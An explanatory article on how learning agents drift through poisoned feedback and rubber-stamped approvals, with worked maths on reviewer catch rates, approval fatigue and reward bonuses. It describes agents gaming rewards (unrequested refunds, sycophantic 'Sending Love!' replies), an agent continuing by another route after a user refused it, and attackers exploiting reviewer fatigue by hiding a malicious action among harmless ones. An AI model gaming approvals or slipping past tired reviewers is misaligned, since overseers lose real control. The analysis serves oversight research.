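# Feedback poisoning and rubber-stamped approvals: how learning agents pick up bias and drift from their objectives

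## How agents learn from outcomes and human approvals

A learning agent is an AI system that takes actions and changes its later behaviour based on feedback about them. The feedback may be an outcome, such as a software test that passes or a customer who stops complaining. It may also be a person's judgement, such as a star rating, a choice between two drafts or a click on "approve". Ordinary use produces large numbers of these signals, so companies use them to keep improving coding assistants and customer-service systems after release.

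An agent can learn from bad feedback as readily as from good feedback. Feedback poisoning means deliberately giving an agent false ratings, labels or outcomes so that it learns something its designers do not want. A rubber-stamped approval is a sign-off given without a check that could change the decision, though the person giving it may mean no harm. Either can lead to objective drift, a lasting shift in what an agent acts to achieve, away from what its designers want.

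### Once round the loop

In a hypothetical company, an agent answers customer complaints. It can't pay refunds itself, so it proposes them, such as £40 for a late parcel, and a human reviewer approves or rejects each proposal. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each approval and 0 if the proposal is rejected or it doesn't propose a refund.

A customer complains about a late parcel, the agent proposes a refund, and the reviewer clicks "approve". The software stores the complaint, the proposal and a 1 for the approval. A later update uses this record and thousands of others to change the agent, which becomes more likely to propose a refund the next time a parcel is late. The reviewer sees that proposal too, so the agent's new behaviour affects which cases the reviewer judges and therefore which records the next update uses. This is a feedback loop, a cycle in which an agent's behaviour affects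 the data or judgements it later learns from.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, write one turn of the loop as

$$\theta_{i+1} = f(\theta_i, \tau_i, r_i)$$

Here $\theta_i$ stands for the parts of the agent that can change (the model, its memory, its tools and its workflow), $\tau_i$ for the sequence of steps the agent took on task $i$, $r_i$ for the feedback, and $f$ for the update procedure. The update is the same whether or not the agent deserved $r_i$. One of the paper's opening examples resembles that of the invented company. A service agent comes to associate refunds with good ratings and starts offering refunds to customers who never asked. The same kind of shortcut also appeared in the paper's experiments on agent memory.

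The policy is the rule, usually a trained model, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The reward is the number that training is designed to increase. The intended objective is what the designers want the agent to achieve. At the refund company, that means paying the customers who are owed money and turning down the rest, but the reward counts approvals. Some gap between the reward and the intended objective is hard to avoid, because nobody can write down exactly what people want from a model. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* therefore calls records of human preferences a "proxy signal".

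Preference tuning means training a model to make approved or preferred responses more likely. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second model learns to predict human preferences and then scores the first model's output. Other methods skip the second model and, as the edition from Manning explains, adjust the first one directly on the preference data. Many reinforcement-learning versions rest on an update of this shape, which Lambert puts at the centre of the subject:

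$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that a policy with weights $\theta$ takes action $a$ in situation $s$, and the gradient is the direction to move the weights to raise that probability. $\Psi$ is a score for how well the action turned out. Training makes the action more likely if the score is positive and less likely if it is negative. Engineers often subtract an average reward first, so that an action gets a positive score only if it does better than the policy's usual result.

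Suppose the refund company's agent proposes a refund on a share $q$ of doubtful complaints, and the reviewer approves a share $m$ of those proposals. The average reward per doubtful complaint is $qm$. As long as $m$ is above zero, the agent gets more reward by proposing refunds more often, and the merits of the complaints affect the reward only to the extent that the reviewer's decisions reflect them.

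### Cursor Tab: acceptance as reward

Cursor is a code editor with AI built in, now called Grok Build (Bonifacic, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026). Its makers have published an unusually plain account of how they turn programmers' acceptance of suggestions into reward. After every keystroke or cursor movement, Cursor's Tab model predicts the programmer's next edit. If the model is confident enough, the editor shows the prediction as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept with the Tab key. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, a September 2025 post on Cursor's blog, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report that the model handles more than 400 million requests a day.

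Too many bad suggestions distract people, so the model has to learn when to show nothing. Jackson and colleagues start from a target: show a suggestion if its chance of acceptance is at least 25%. They then assign a reward of 0.75 to an accepted suggestion, −0.25 to a rejected one, and 0 when the model shows nothing. If $p$ is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

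$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

which is positive exactly when $p$ exceeds 0.25. A suggestion with a 40% chance earns 0.15 on average and is worth showing. One with a 10% chance loses 0.15, and silence, at 0, does better.

More generally, with a reward of $a$ for acceptance and $-b$ for rejection, showing a suggestion has a positive expected reward when its probability of acceptance $p > b/(a+b)$. Rewards of 3 and −1 would therefore set the same 25% threshold. At the refund company, $b$ is zero, so the threshold is zero and a proposal with a 1% chance of approval is still worth making. The 25% threshold is also an illustration, as Jackson and colleagues add that their actual reward is more complicated and accounts for the size of the suggestion and the chance to jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more.

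An older approach leaves the suggesting model unchanged and filters its suggestions. Jackson and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis of GitHub Copilot, a rival assistant, which found a small statistical model with 11 inputs that hid any suggestion scoring below 15%. Cursor instead changed the Tab model itself. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and its accept rate was 28% higher. If that 28% is a relative rise and the number of requests stayed the same, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the new version mostly dropped suggestions that people would have rejected.

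This kind of training requires a feedback loop. The update formula gives a correct estimate only for actions sampled from the policy being trained, and after each update the old samples come from an earlier policy. Cursor therefore has to release every new version to users to collect the data for the next. According to the 2025 post, that cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours.

Training on user responses also requires a rule for what counts as a rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* documents an open-source version of the method in which the editor records "accepted" when the user presses Tab and "rejected" when the user makes other edits or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. Under this rule, a good suggestion is recorded as rejected if a programmer studies it for 12 seconds, and any suggestion is recorded as accepted if the programmer presses Tab without reading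 it.

### Where the lesson is kept

A lesson from feedback can end up in the model's weights, in the agent's memory, or in a standing rule. Where it is stored determines how soon the agent's behaviour changes and how hard the lesson is to remove.

Weights are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. Changing them has traditionally been slow. Each update requires training infrastructure and new evaluation and safety checks, and it risks making the model forget older skills (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026, *Learning on the Job*). At Airbnb, where human support staff work with AI-drafted replies, updating the models used to take three months. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company cut this to weeks by collecting feedback during live work. Forty support workers saw pairs of candidate replies, marked which was better and whether they had adopted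 one, and gave reasons. Human and AI checkers looked for conflicts between what the workers marked and what they did with the customer. The company then used the records, from more than 5,000 cases, for training.

The delay can be far shorter. Cursor's cycles for Tab and for its coding agent, Composer, take hours. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) updates a personal assistant's weights from ordinary conversation, without an approval button. A second model rates each answer as good, bad or neither based on the user's next message, and a repeated question counts as dissatisfaction. With simulated users, the assistant adapted to individual preferences in about ten sessions.

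A lesson stored in the model's weights is harder to undo. A company that kept the previous version can restore it, but loses everything the model has learned since, including the good lessons. The clean way to remove one lesson and keep the others is to retrain the model without the offending data, but Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) call retraining from scratch prohibitively costly in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*. When they applied three cheaper procedures, known as machine unlearning, to two small models, the models replaced the deleted fact with an invented answer instead of declining to answer.

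Agent memory consists of records or lessons from past tasks that software adds to the model's input. It can change the agent's behaviour on the very next task without changing the model's weights. In a system built by Tablan and colleagues, whose company makes memory software, the agent finishes a task, is told whether it was right or wrong, and writes at most one short rule of the form "when this happens, do that". It can search for and read stored rules before later tasks. This single bit of feedback per task was enough to raise success on a set of banking problems to 1.6 times the level without memory, but the verdicts in that experiment were always correct. Tablan and colleagues give sign-off by a human reviewer as one real-world equivalent of these verdicts, and human sign-offs are less reliable.

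Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also keeps notes for itself. According to Anthropic's documentation, one category of these notes holds "corrections you give Claude and approaches you confirm". The software loads an index of the notes at the start of each conversation. The model treats the notes as context, so it usually follows them but is not forced to.

The notes are plain text files that stay until the user or the model edits or deletes them, so a single note is easy to undo. A larger store is harder to correct because software may already have condensed the original record into a summary, indexed it, or merged it into a user profile. Lin and colleagues point out that deleting the original leaves all of those in place. The store that Tablan and colleagues tested also derives new rules from clusters of old ones. *Agentic Unlearning* (2026) describes "backflow", in which a model regenerates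 deleted material from its own parameters and the material can then return to memory. Both papers on unlearning are about removing information such as private facts, but a false lesson about refunds would leave the same kinds of copies.

Standing rules, which users create by choosing an "always allow" option, are the quickest kind of lesson for an agent to learn and the simplest to revoke. When Claude Code asks permission to run a shell command, the user can answer "Yes, and don't ask again". The program then saves a rule that applies to every future session in the same code repository. According to Anthropic's documentation, the program enforces these rules and the model cannot influence them. A change takes effect the next time the agent uses a tool, and the user can list the rules and remove any of them with one command.

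Unlike the other two, a standing rule leaves the policy unchanged and removes the reviewer. If the refund company's reviewer ticks "always allow refunds under £50", the agent is no more likely to propose those refunds than before, but nobody reviews them any more. Deleting the rule restores the reviews but doesn't recover refunds already paid, and if the software logged each automatic payment as an approval, those records may already be in the training data.

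### Four faults in the feedback

Feedback can mislead a learning agent in several ways, of which only feedback poisoning requires an attacker. They are easy to confuse because the agent may end up behaving the same way in each case.

In feedback poisoning, someone deliberately supplies false signals so that the agent learns the wrong thing. At the refund company, a reviewer could do this by approving bogus claims for accomplices. If the company also trained the agent on customer ratings, a group of customers could collude to give it top ratings whenever it proposed refunds they were not owed.

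A long queue is enough to cause rubber-stamping. The reviewer has nothing to gain from bad refunds and would reject one on reading it, but has stopped reading. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that users who face one permission prompt after another develop "approval fatigue". They warn that if developers then treat these tired approvals as evidence of success, training can favour whatever gets approved with the least thought, such as confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. This is a position paper based on earlier research on automation, and it reports no training run in which this happened.

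Honest and attentive people can still favour the wrong qualities. A reviewer who reads every proposal may prefer the ones that are well written, though fluent writing is a poor guide to whether a parcel was really late. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users preferred and trusted models that agreed with them more. Using Airbnb data, Zhao and colleagues trained a model on replies that support workers had marked as better. Its helpfulness score rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but its citation score, which measures how far the model's cited sources overlap with those a person cited, fell from 0.123 to 0.109. When they kept only the preferred replies that workers had also adopted, helpfulness was 0.718 and citation was 0.137. The workers' preferences were presumably sincere in both runs, but they sometimes preferred a draft that they were not willing to use.

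Selective feedback exists only for the actions the agent chose to take. Even when every recorded verdict is careful and correct, the missing verdicts can hide mistakes. When Cursor Tab withholds a suggestion, the reward is 0 whether or not the programmer would have welcomed it. When the refund agent proposes nothing, the reviewer never sees the complaint, so a customer with a good claim goes unpaid and there is no sign of a mistake. Policy-gradient training partly remedies this because the policy acts somewhat at random and occasionally tries unlikely actions. But as an action becomes rarer, the agent receives fewer verdicts that could show it was right.

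These faults can occur together, and they would be hard to tell apart in the refund company's records. The database records an accomplice's approval, a tired reviewer's click and a considered vote for a well-written but mistaken proposal all as 1. It has no approval or rejection for the customer whom the agent wrongly turned away.

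## What an approval tells the agent when nobody has checked

An approval is evidence that an action was good only if the reviewer would have been less likely to approve a bad one. Two rates describe how well a reviewer tells good actions from bad ones. The catch rate, $h$, is the share of bad actions the reviewer rejects, and the false-rejection rate, $f$, is the share of good actions the reviewer rejects. At the refund company, a reviewer with a high $h$ and a low $f$ rejects most of the refunds that customers are not owed and few of those that they are owed.

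### From a click to a probability

Let $\beta$ be the share of proposals that are bad before anyone reviews them. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the share of approved proposals that are bad:

$$P(\text{bad} \mid \text{approved}) = \frac{\beta(1-h)}{\beta(1-h) + (1-\beta)(1-f)}$$

The top line counts the bad proposals that get past the reviewer, and the bottom line counts all the proposals that do.

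Suppose the agent makes 10,000 proposals and 100 of them, or 1%, are bad. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of bad proposals and wrongly rejects 3% of good ones will reject about 14 of the bad ones and 297 of the 9,900 good ones. That leaves 86 bad proposals among 9,689 approvals, or 0.89%, which is barely below the 1% risk before review. A reviewer who catches 90% of bad proposals and wrongly rejects the same share of good ones approves 10 bad proposals among 9,613 approvals, or 0.10%.

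The rule is simpler when written in odds:

$$\text{odds of bad after approval} = \text{odds of bad before} \times \frac{1-h}{1-f}$$

The fraction on the right is the reviewer's whole contribution. It is 0.89 for the reviewer who catches 13.6% and 0.10 for the one who catches 90%. When $h$ equals $f$, the fraction is 1 and an approval carries no information. This is true of a reviewer who approves everything, but also of one who rejects every thirtieth proposal without reading any of them, so occasional rejections don't prove that a reviewer reads the proposals. Adding more weak reviewers is a poor remedy, because it would take about 20 approvals from people who catch 13.6% to match one from the person who catches 90%, and even that assumes they all overlook different things.

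Rejections also become less informative. Bad proposals make up 23% of what the stronger reviewer rejects but only 4.4% of what the weaker one rejects. If the company trained its agent on the weaker reviewer's verdicts, a bad refund would earn an average reward of 0.86 and a good one 0.97.

Both the 1% and the 3% are assumptions. The experiment that produced the 13.6% reported no false-rejection rate, so the 3% is instead the share of permission prompts that Claude Code users reject in ordinary work. If nearly all of those prompts are for safe actions, $f$ must be close to 3%. The risk after approval hardly depends on $f$, since it would be 0.87% with $f$ at zero and 0.94% with $f$ at 8%.

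### What reviewers caught

The experiment appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an August announcement that an automated check would replace most permission prompts. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it described as a coding study, in which they worked with the agent in a purpose-built environment. They knew the vendor was evaluating them but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even when approved.

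The 13.6% catch rate comes from 143 of 1,053 testers rejecting the command, with a sampling error of about two percentage points either way. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Under the assumptions above, an early approval lowers a 1% risk to 0.86%, and a late one lowers it to 0.98%.

Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a classifier (a second model) judges each of the agent's actions. The classifier blocked 937 commands (89%), and its block rate stayed flat as sessions got longer. It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed six that testers had stopped.

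The 13.6% figure may not apply to other people and settings. The testers were not working in their own codebases, so they may have been less careful than programmers whose own files are at risk. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. Anthropic was also justifying a product change. In March, its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had been more guarded about the alternative, a classifier. It reported that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, and conceded that switching to it was "arguably a regression" for anyone who approves every action carefully.

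Some evidence from real use is consistent with the experiment. Anthropic regraded sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But a model did the grading, and users who approved actions manually may have been doing riskier work.

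Other experiments in 2026 found higher catch rates. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 unpaid volunteers to make 12 approval decisions each. Half the requests were malicious, and many of those looked harmless on their own. In one scenario, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals, but the agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and, several steps later, asks to send the file to the auditor. Nothing is wrong with the tool, the recipient or the file name. Volunteers who saw a conventional prompt caught 45% of the malicious requests and rejected 8% of the legitimate ones. When the prompt also showed the user's original restriction, the agent's past steps and their combined effect, volunteers caught 76% but rejected 14% of legitimate requests and took about twice as long.

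Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant for a day of email and travel. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. The 34 participants who approved or denied every action blocked 59.6% of these and let through 94.1% of the necessary ones. Only 21% approved a public post announcing that the user was travelling, but 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport. The share of bad actions that reviewers catch therefore depends on which kinds the agent takes, and it will be lower when the agent's errors look helpful.

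| Experiment | Share of bad actions shown | Catch rate | False-rejection rate | Risk after approval, if 1% before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, paid testers | One prompt per session | 13.6% | 3% (assumed) | 0.89% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 50% | 45% | 8% | 0.60% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 39% | 59.6% | 5.9% | 0.43% |
| Hossain and colleagues, prompt with history and effect | 50% | 76% | 14% | 0.28% |

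The last column is probably too favourable for every experiment except Anthropic's. It applies catch rates from tests in which bad actions were common to a job in which they are rare, and people miss a larger share of bad actions when there are fewer to find.

### A 97% approval rate fits almost any reviewer

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports that users of Kiro, Amazon's coding tool, approved 97.1% of requests in a one-week sample. Anthropic and Amazon both present these figures as a sign that people are clicking without reading, and both were launching an automated reviewer at the time.

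An obvious objection is that 97% may be the right answer. Most prompts ask to run a test or edit a file, and a perfect reviewer would approve all of those. Anthropic itself grants that most prompts are likely to be for safe, routine commands. The objection is correct as far as it goes, because nobody can infer carelessness from the approval rate alone. Nobody can infer care from it either. The approval rate $A$ depends on three unknowns:

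$$A = 1 - \beta h - (1-\beta) f$$

Very different combinations of these produce exactly 97%.

| Bad actions before review | Catch rate | False-rejection rate | Approval rate | Bad actions among those approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 100% | 0% | 97% | 0% |
| 1% | 90% | 2.1% | 97% | 0.10% |
| 1% | 13.6% | 2.9% | 97% | 0.89% |
| 1% | 3% | 3% | 97% | 1% |
| 20% | 13.6% | 0.35% | 97% | 17.8% |

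The top row describes a flawless reviewer, and the fourth describes one who rejects at random. In the bottom row, the agent is dangerous and the reviewer stops almost nothing, but a manager who looked only at the approval rate would see no difference.

Tracking the approval rate over time doesn't help much. In the earlier example, replacing the reviewer who catches 13.6% with the one who catches 90% lowers the approval rate from 96.9% to 96.1%, a change that a slightly different week's work could easily produce. Anthropic reported 93% in March and 97% in August. Users may have grown more tired, the agent may have improved, or the software may have begun asking about different things.

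The rejection rate does limit how many bad actions reviewers can be catching. If they reject 3% of all actions, the bad actions they catch can't exceed 3% of the total. So if an independent audit found that 10% of the agent's actions were bad, the catch rate could be at most 30%. Calculating that limit requires the audit, and to measure $h$, someone has to know which actions were bad without relying on the reviewer's verdict, for instance by planting test cases whose right answers are known in advance.

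Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. They are evidently able to read a proposal and refuse it, so the 3% rejection rate is harder to explain by a general reluctance to say no. But users often reject a plan because they prefer another approach, and a plan has many more parts to disagree with than a single command. The gap between 39% and 3% suggests that users give plans more attention, but it doesn't show how many dangerous commands they miss.

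### Why people stop noticing

Makers of coding agents most often attribute unchecked approvals to repetition, which leads to approval fatigue. Users also have work to finish, and every careful reading delays it. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the same person has to pursue a goal and police the agent pursuing it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against reading repeated approval as growing trust, since it may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving. After one practitioner in the study refused several requests, the agent carried on by another route, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limit. Experiences like that give people little reason to keep refusing.

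Fatigue can lead users to stop reviewing altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving agents and users' files, and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, approval was automatic, which happens, for example, when a user turns on a mode that allows everything.

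In 31, the prompt itself was uninformative because it showed a command but not what the command would do to the files. A request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. Showing people the contents may not be enough either. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. The command that players missed most often was "npm run analyze", which runs a script stored in the project. 64.7% of players approved it, although the game's history log, just above the prompt, showed that the script sent data to an outside server. Players chose to take part and knew that threats were coming, so they were presumably more alert than people at work, but they were also in a hurry.

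Threats made up about 34% of the commands in that game. They are far rarer in real work, and rarity alone makes people miss a larger share of them. Psychologists have studied this effect in visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray image. In the original laboratory experiment, by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in 50% of images and 30% when they appeared in 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

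Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases had cancer. The radiologists had missed a much higher percentage of the same cancers in their daily work. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that airport screeners show the effect too and that it has proved hard to reduce.

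*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that when targets are rare, searchers find a smaller share of them, raise fewer false alarms, and decide more quickly that nothing is there. For approvals, this means that $h$ and $f$ both fall. The approval rate then rises while each approval becomes less informative, so a company could mistake the higher rate for an improvement in its agent.

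Some of this is reasonable. Suppose a feature is ten times as common among bad commands as among good ones. If half of all commands are bad, the odds that a command with this feature is bad are 10 to 1. If 1% are bad, the odds are about 1 to 10, and a reviewer who approves the command will usually be right. Whether approving it is wise depends on how much damage a bad command could do. Reading a shell command is different from searching an X-ray image, though, so the effect may not be the same size.

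The agent's own opinion also influences reviewers. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Anchoring is the pull of whatever answer a person sees before forming one. An approval prompt invites both because it shows the proposal before asking for a view. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports a randomised trial in which 50 practitioners of causal inference analysed data with an AI coding agent and recommended a policy. At four points in the analysis there were two defensible options, and a coin flip decided which one the agent would favour. The participants didn't know this. They went with the agent's choice 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When later asked to justify their decisions, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

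Neither option was wrong, so the trial could not measure how often participants catch errors, and some participants may have been right to be persuaded. The result still matters for a learning agent, because if experts approve whichever option the agent favours, it gets its own preference back as a human judgement.

The last cause takes longest to appear. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described industrial plants where a computer ran the process and a person watched for faults. She argued that this arrangement weakens the abilities it depends on, because manual skills deteriorate without use and people learn how a process behaves only by working with it. The first people to supervise an automated plant rely on what they learned while running it by hand, but their successors never learn it. Citing experiments on vigilance from 1950, she added that even a highly motivated person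 can't spend more than about half an hour watching a source on which very little happens. Managers sometimes made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are", and clicking "approve" demands even less attention.

Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument to AI agents. They cite reports of developers who become distant from the code they have to review, assume that code is correct because it passes its tests, and treat the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do. They also answer the objection that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. A search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan that is already running. That difference is real, but it doesn't rule out adaptation, and there is still little evidence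 that people who oversee agents lose skill. There is much better evidence that attention falls within a single session.

### Attention as a budget

If each prompt uses up some of the reviewer's attention, asking for more approvals can make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, turns this idea into a simulation. A filter gives every action a risk score, runs the low-scoring ones automatically and sends the rest to a reviewer. The reviewer's reliability after $\ell$ reviews is

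$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02 \times \max(0,\, \ell - C)\bigr)$$

where $C$ is the number of reviews the person can do before tiring. With $C$ set to 25, the reviewer catches everything up to the 25th review, half of the dangerous actions by the 50th, and one in five from the 65th onwards.

Turan ran this on 125 coding-agent actions, chosen to be difficult, of which 83 were dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. Sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. The best setting sent 64% of actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. It allowed some dangerous actions to run without review, but the reviewer was fresher for the rest. When Turan raised the reviewer's capacity to 50 reviews, the best share to send rose to 72%, and the reviewer still did worse when sent every action.

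An attacker could exploit the same limit by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. In the simulation with a capacity of 25, such an attack had a 40% chance of success after 50 harmless actions when the filter sent 88% of routine actions for approval. When the filter sent 26%, the attack never succeeded after fewer than about 100 harmless actions.

This is a model, not a human study. Turan chose the shape of the fatigue curve and acknowledges that the benefit of asking less often follows from that choice. One person judged which actions were dangerous, and three AI-simulated reviewers with different attitudes to risk agreed only moderately about the same actions. Anthropic's testers did get worse as the prompts accumulated, which supports the direction of the curve. Its starting point is much too generous, since the modelled reviewer begins by catching everything and the testers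 began by catching about 17%.

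## How weak approval lets the objective drift

A reviewer who approves nearly everything gives the agent little to learn from, but that alone doesn't push it towards bad behaviour. The objective drifts when something else also affects the reward, such as a bonus for speed or a writing style that reviewers tend not to question. An agent can also lose a good habit by chance if its feedback doesn't reinforce that habit.

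### Approving everything gives no direction

Suppose every action earns the same reward, $c$. Averaged over all the actions the policy might take, the policy-gradient update becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[c\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\bigr] = c\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s) = c\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s) = 0$$

The last step holds because the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the weights are. Each approval makes the approved action more likely and the others less likely, and on average these changes cancel.

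Any single batch of samples still moves the weights a little in a random direction. This movement stops if training first subtracts the batch's average reward, since every score is then zero. Many current methods sample several answers to the same problem and subtract the group's average reward from each answer's reward. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of errors in automatic checkers, points out that a group of answers that all get the same reward contributes nothing to training. A reviewer who approved 97% of answers at random would approve every answer in about 78% of groups of eight ($0.97^8 \approx 0.78$).

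Uniform approval gives the same reward to every action that reaches the reviewer, but the refund agent gets 0 when it proposes nothing. Training on uniform approvals therefore still pushes the agent to offer refunds to everyone.

### Skipped reviews shrink the signal

Now suppose the reviewer approves a random share $u$ of proposals unread and judges the rest with the usual catch rate $h$ and false-rejection rate $f$. The gap between the approval rates of good and bad proposals is

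$$\bigl[u + (1-u)(1-f)\bigr] - \bigl[u + (1-u)(1-h)\bigr] = (1-u)(h-f)$$

Random skipping therefore shrinks the gap but never reverses it. A reviewer with $h$ at 90% and $f$ at 3% who reads only one proposal in eight has a gap of 0.109. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, so their gap would be about the same, 0.106, if they also wrongly rejected 3% of safe ones.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what such a gap does to training. They use Youden's index, $J$, which is the share of good answers a checker accepts minus the share of bad ones it accepts. For approvals, $J = h - f$. If $p$ is the probability that the policy takes a bad action, then under the group-comparison method it changes over time as

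$$\dot{p} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ the standard deviation of the rewards. Bad actions die out if $J$ is positive, hold steady if it is zero, and take over if it is negative. In this model, a weak positive signal leads to the same result as a strong one, only later. Once bad actions are rare, their probability shrinks in proportion to $1/(Jt)$, so training on the weaker reviewer's verdicts takes about eight times as long as training on those of a reviewer who catches 90%.

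Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training a small model to write Python and corrupting its test results at random. Accuracy rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative. But real training runs have a limited length, so slower learning can mean a lower final score. Gupta and Joshi report that when $J$ was 0.3, their model scored 16.0 if most errors were wrong rejections and 14.6 if most were wrong approvals, the kind that rubber-stamping produces. With clean rewards, it scored 20.8.

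The choice of model also matters. In another study that the review covers, a Qwen model trained with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions ($J$ = 0.2) still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. A Llama model collapsed with 30% flipped ($J$ = 0.4), so a positive $J$ does not guarantee that training will succeed. These experiments used random errors in automatic verdicts, and a tired person's errors may be less random.

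### When a bad action pays

Random skipping becomes dangerous when a bad action brings some other benefit. Suppose the refund company adds a bonus, $b$, for closing a complaint quickly. The agent can earn it by proposing a refund without checking the courier's tracking record. Call a proposal "good" if the agent checked and the customer is owed the money, and "bad" if it skipped the check and the customer isn't. A good proposal earns an average reward of $1-f$, and a bad one earns $1-h+b$. The bad one pays better when

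$$b > h - f$$

If the reviewer skips a random share $u$ of proposals, the threshold is $(1-u)(h-f)$. If the agent gets the bonus only for approved proposals, the bad proposal's expected reward is $(1-h)(1+b)$, which exceeds the good proposal's when $b > (h-f)/(1-h)$.

| Catch rate | False-rejection rate | Threshold for an unconditional bonus | Threshold for a bonus that requires approval |
|---|---|---|---|
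| 90% | 3% | 0.87 | 8.7 |
| 13.6% | 3% | 0.106 | 0.12 |
| 5% | 3% | 0.02 | 0.021 |

All bonuses are in units of one approval. With the careful reviewer, speed would have to be worth nearly as much as an approval before the agent gained by skipping the check. The two lower catch rates come from Anthropic's experiment: 13.6% for all sessions and 5% for those that had passed 50 prompts. An unconditional bonus of 0.05 is harmless at 13.6% but favours bad proposals at 5%, so a company that tested its incentives with fresh reviewers could miss the problem.

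A formula in Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia's *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives an idea of how far the policy might move. In the ideal case, training that maximises reward while limiting the distance from the original policy multiplies each action's probability by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here $r$ is the action's reward, and $\beta$ measures how hard training pushes. Training therefore multiplies the odds of a bad proposal against a good one by

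$$e^{\beta\,[\,b-(h-f)\,]}$$

Suppose 1% of proposals are bad at first, the bonus is 0.05 and the catch rate is 5%. Bad proposals then have an advantage of only 0.03, but their share grows to 17% if $\beta$ is 100 and to 80% if $\beta$ is 200. At a catch rate of 13.6%, they almost disappear in both cases.

These figures are illustrative. Nobody has measured such a bonus at a refund company, and the 3% false-rejection rate is an assumption. The condition also covers only which action earns more on average. Even if a shortcut earns more, training can't strengthen it unless the agent tries it.

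Meta has tested a similar bonus on real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which chatbot replies would receive a heart emoji, or "Love" reaction. They then trained three versions of a Llama model, keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety fixed and setting the weight on predicted Love to 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In the live test, which covered at least a million prompts per version, Love reactions rose by 9.7% at a weight of 0.1 and by 28% at 0.3. Helpfulness and safety scores fell, and helpfulness fell further as the weight on Love increased.

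The replies became more cheerful, and when the model was over-optimized it ended them with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The Love signal also penalized proper refusals, because people seldom send a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. Before anyone trained on it, predicted Love had a correlation of 0.95 with users' reactions across ten earlier models, but using it as a reward still lowered the helpfulness scores.

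### When fluent writing gets less scrutiny

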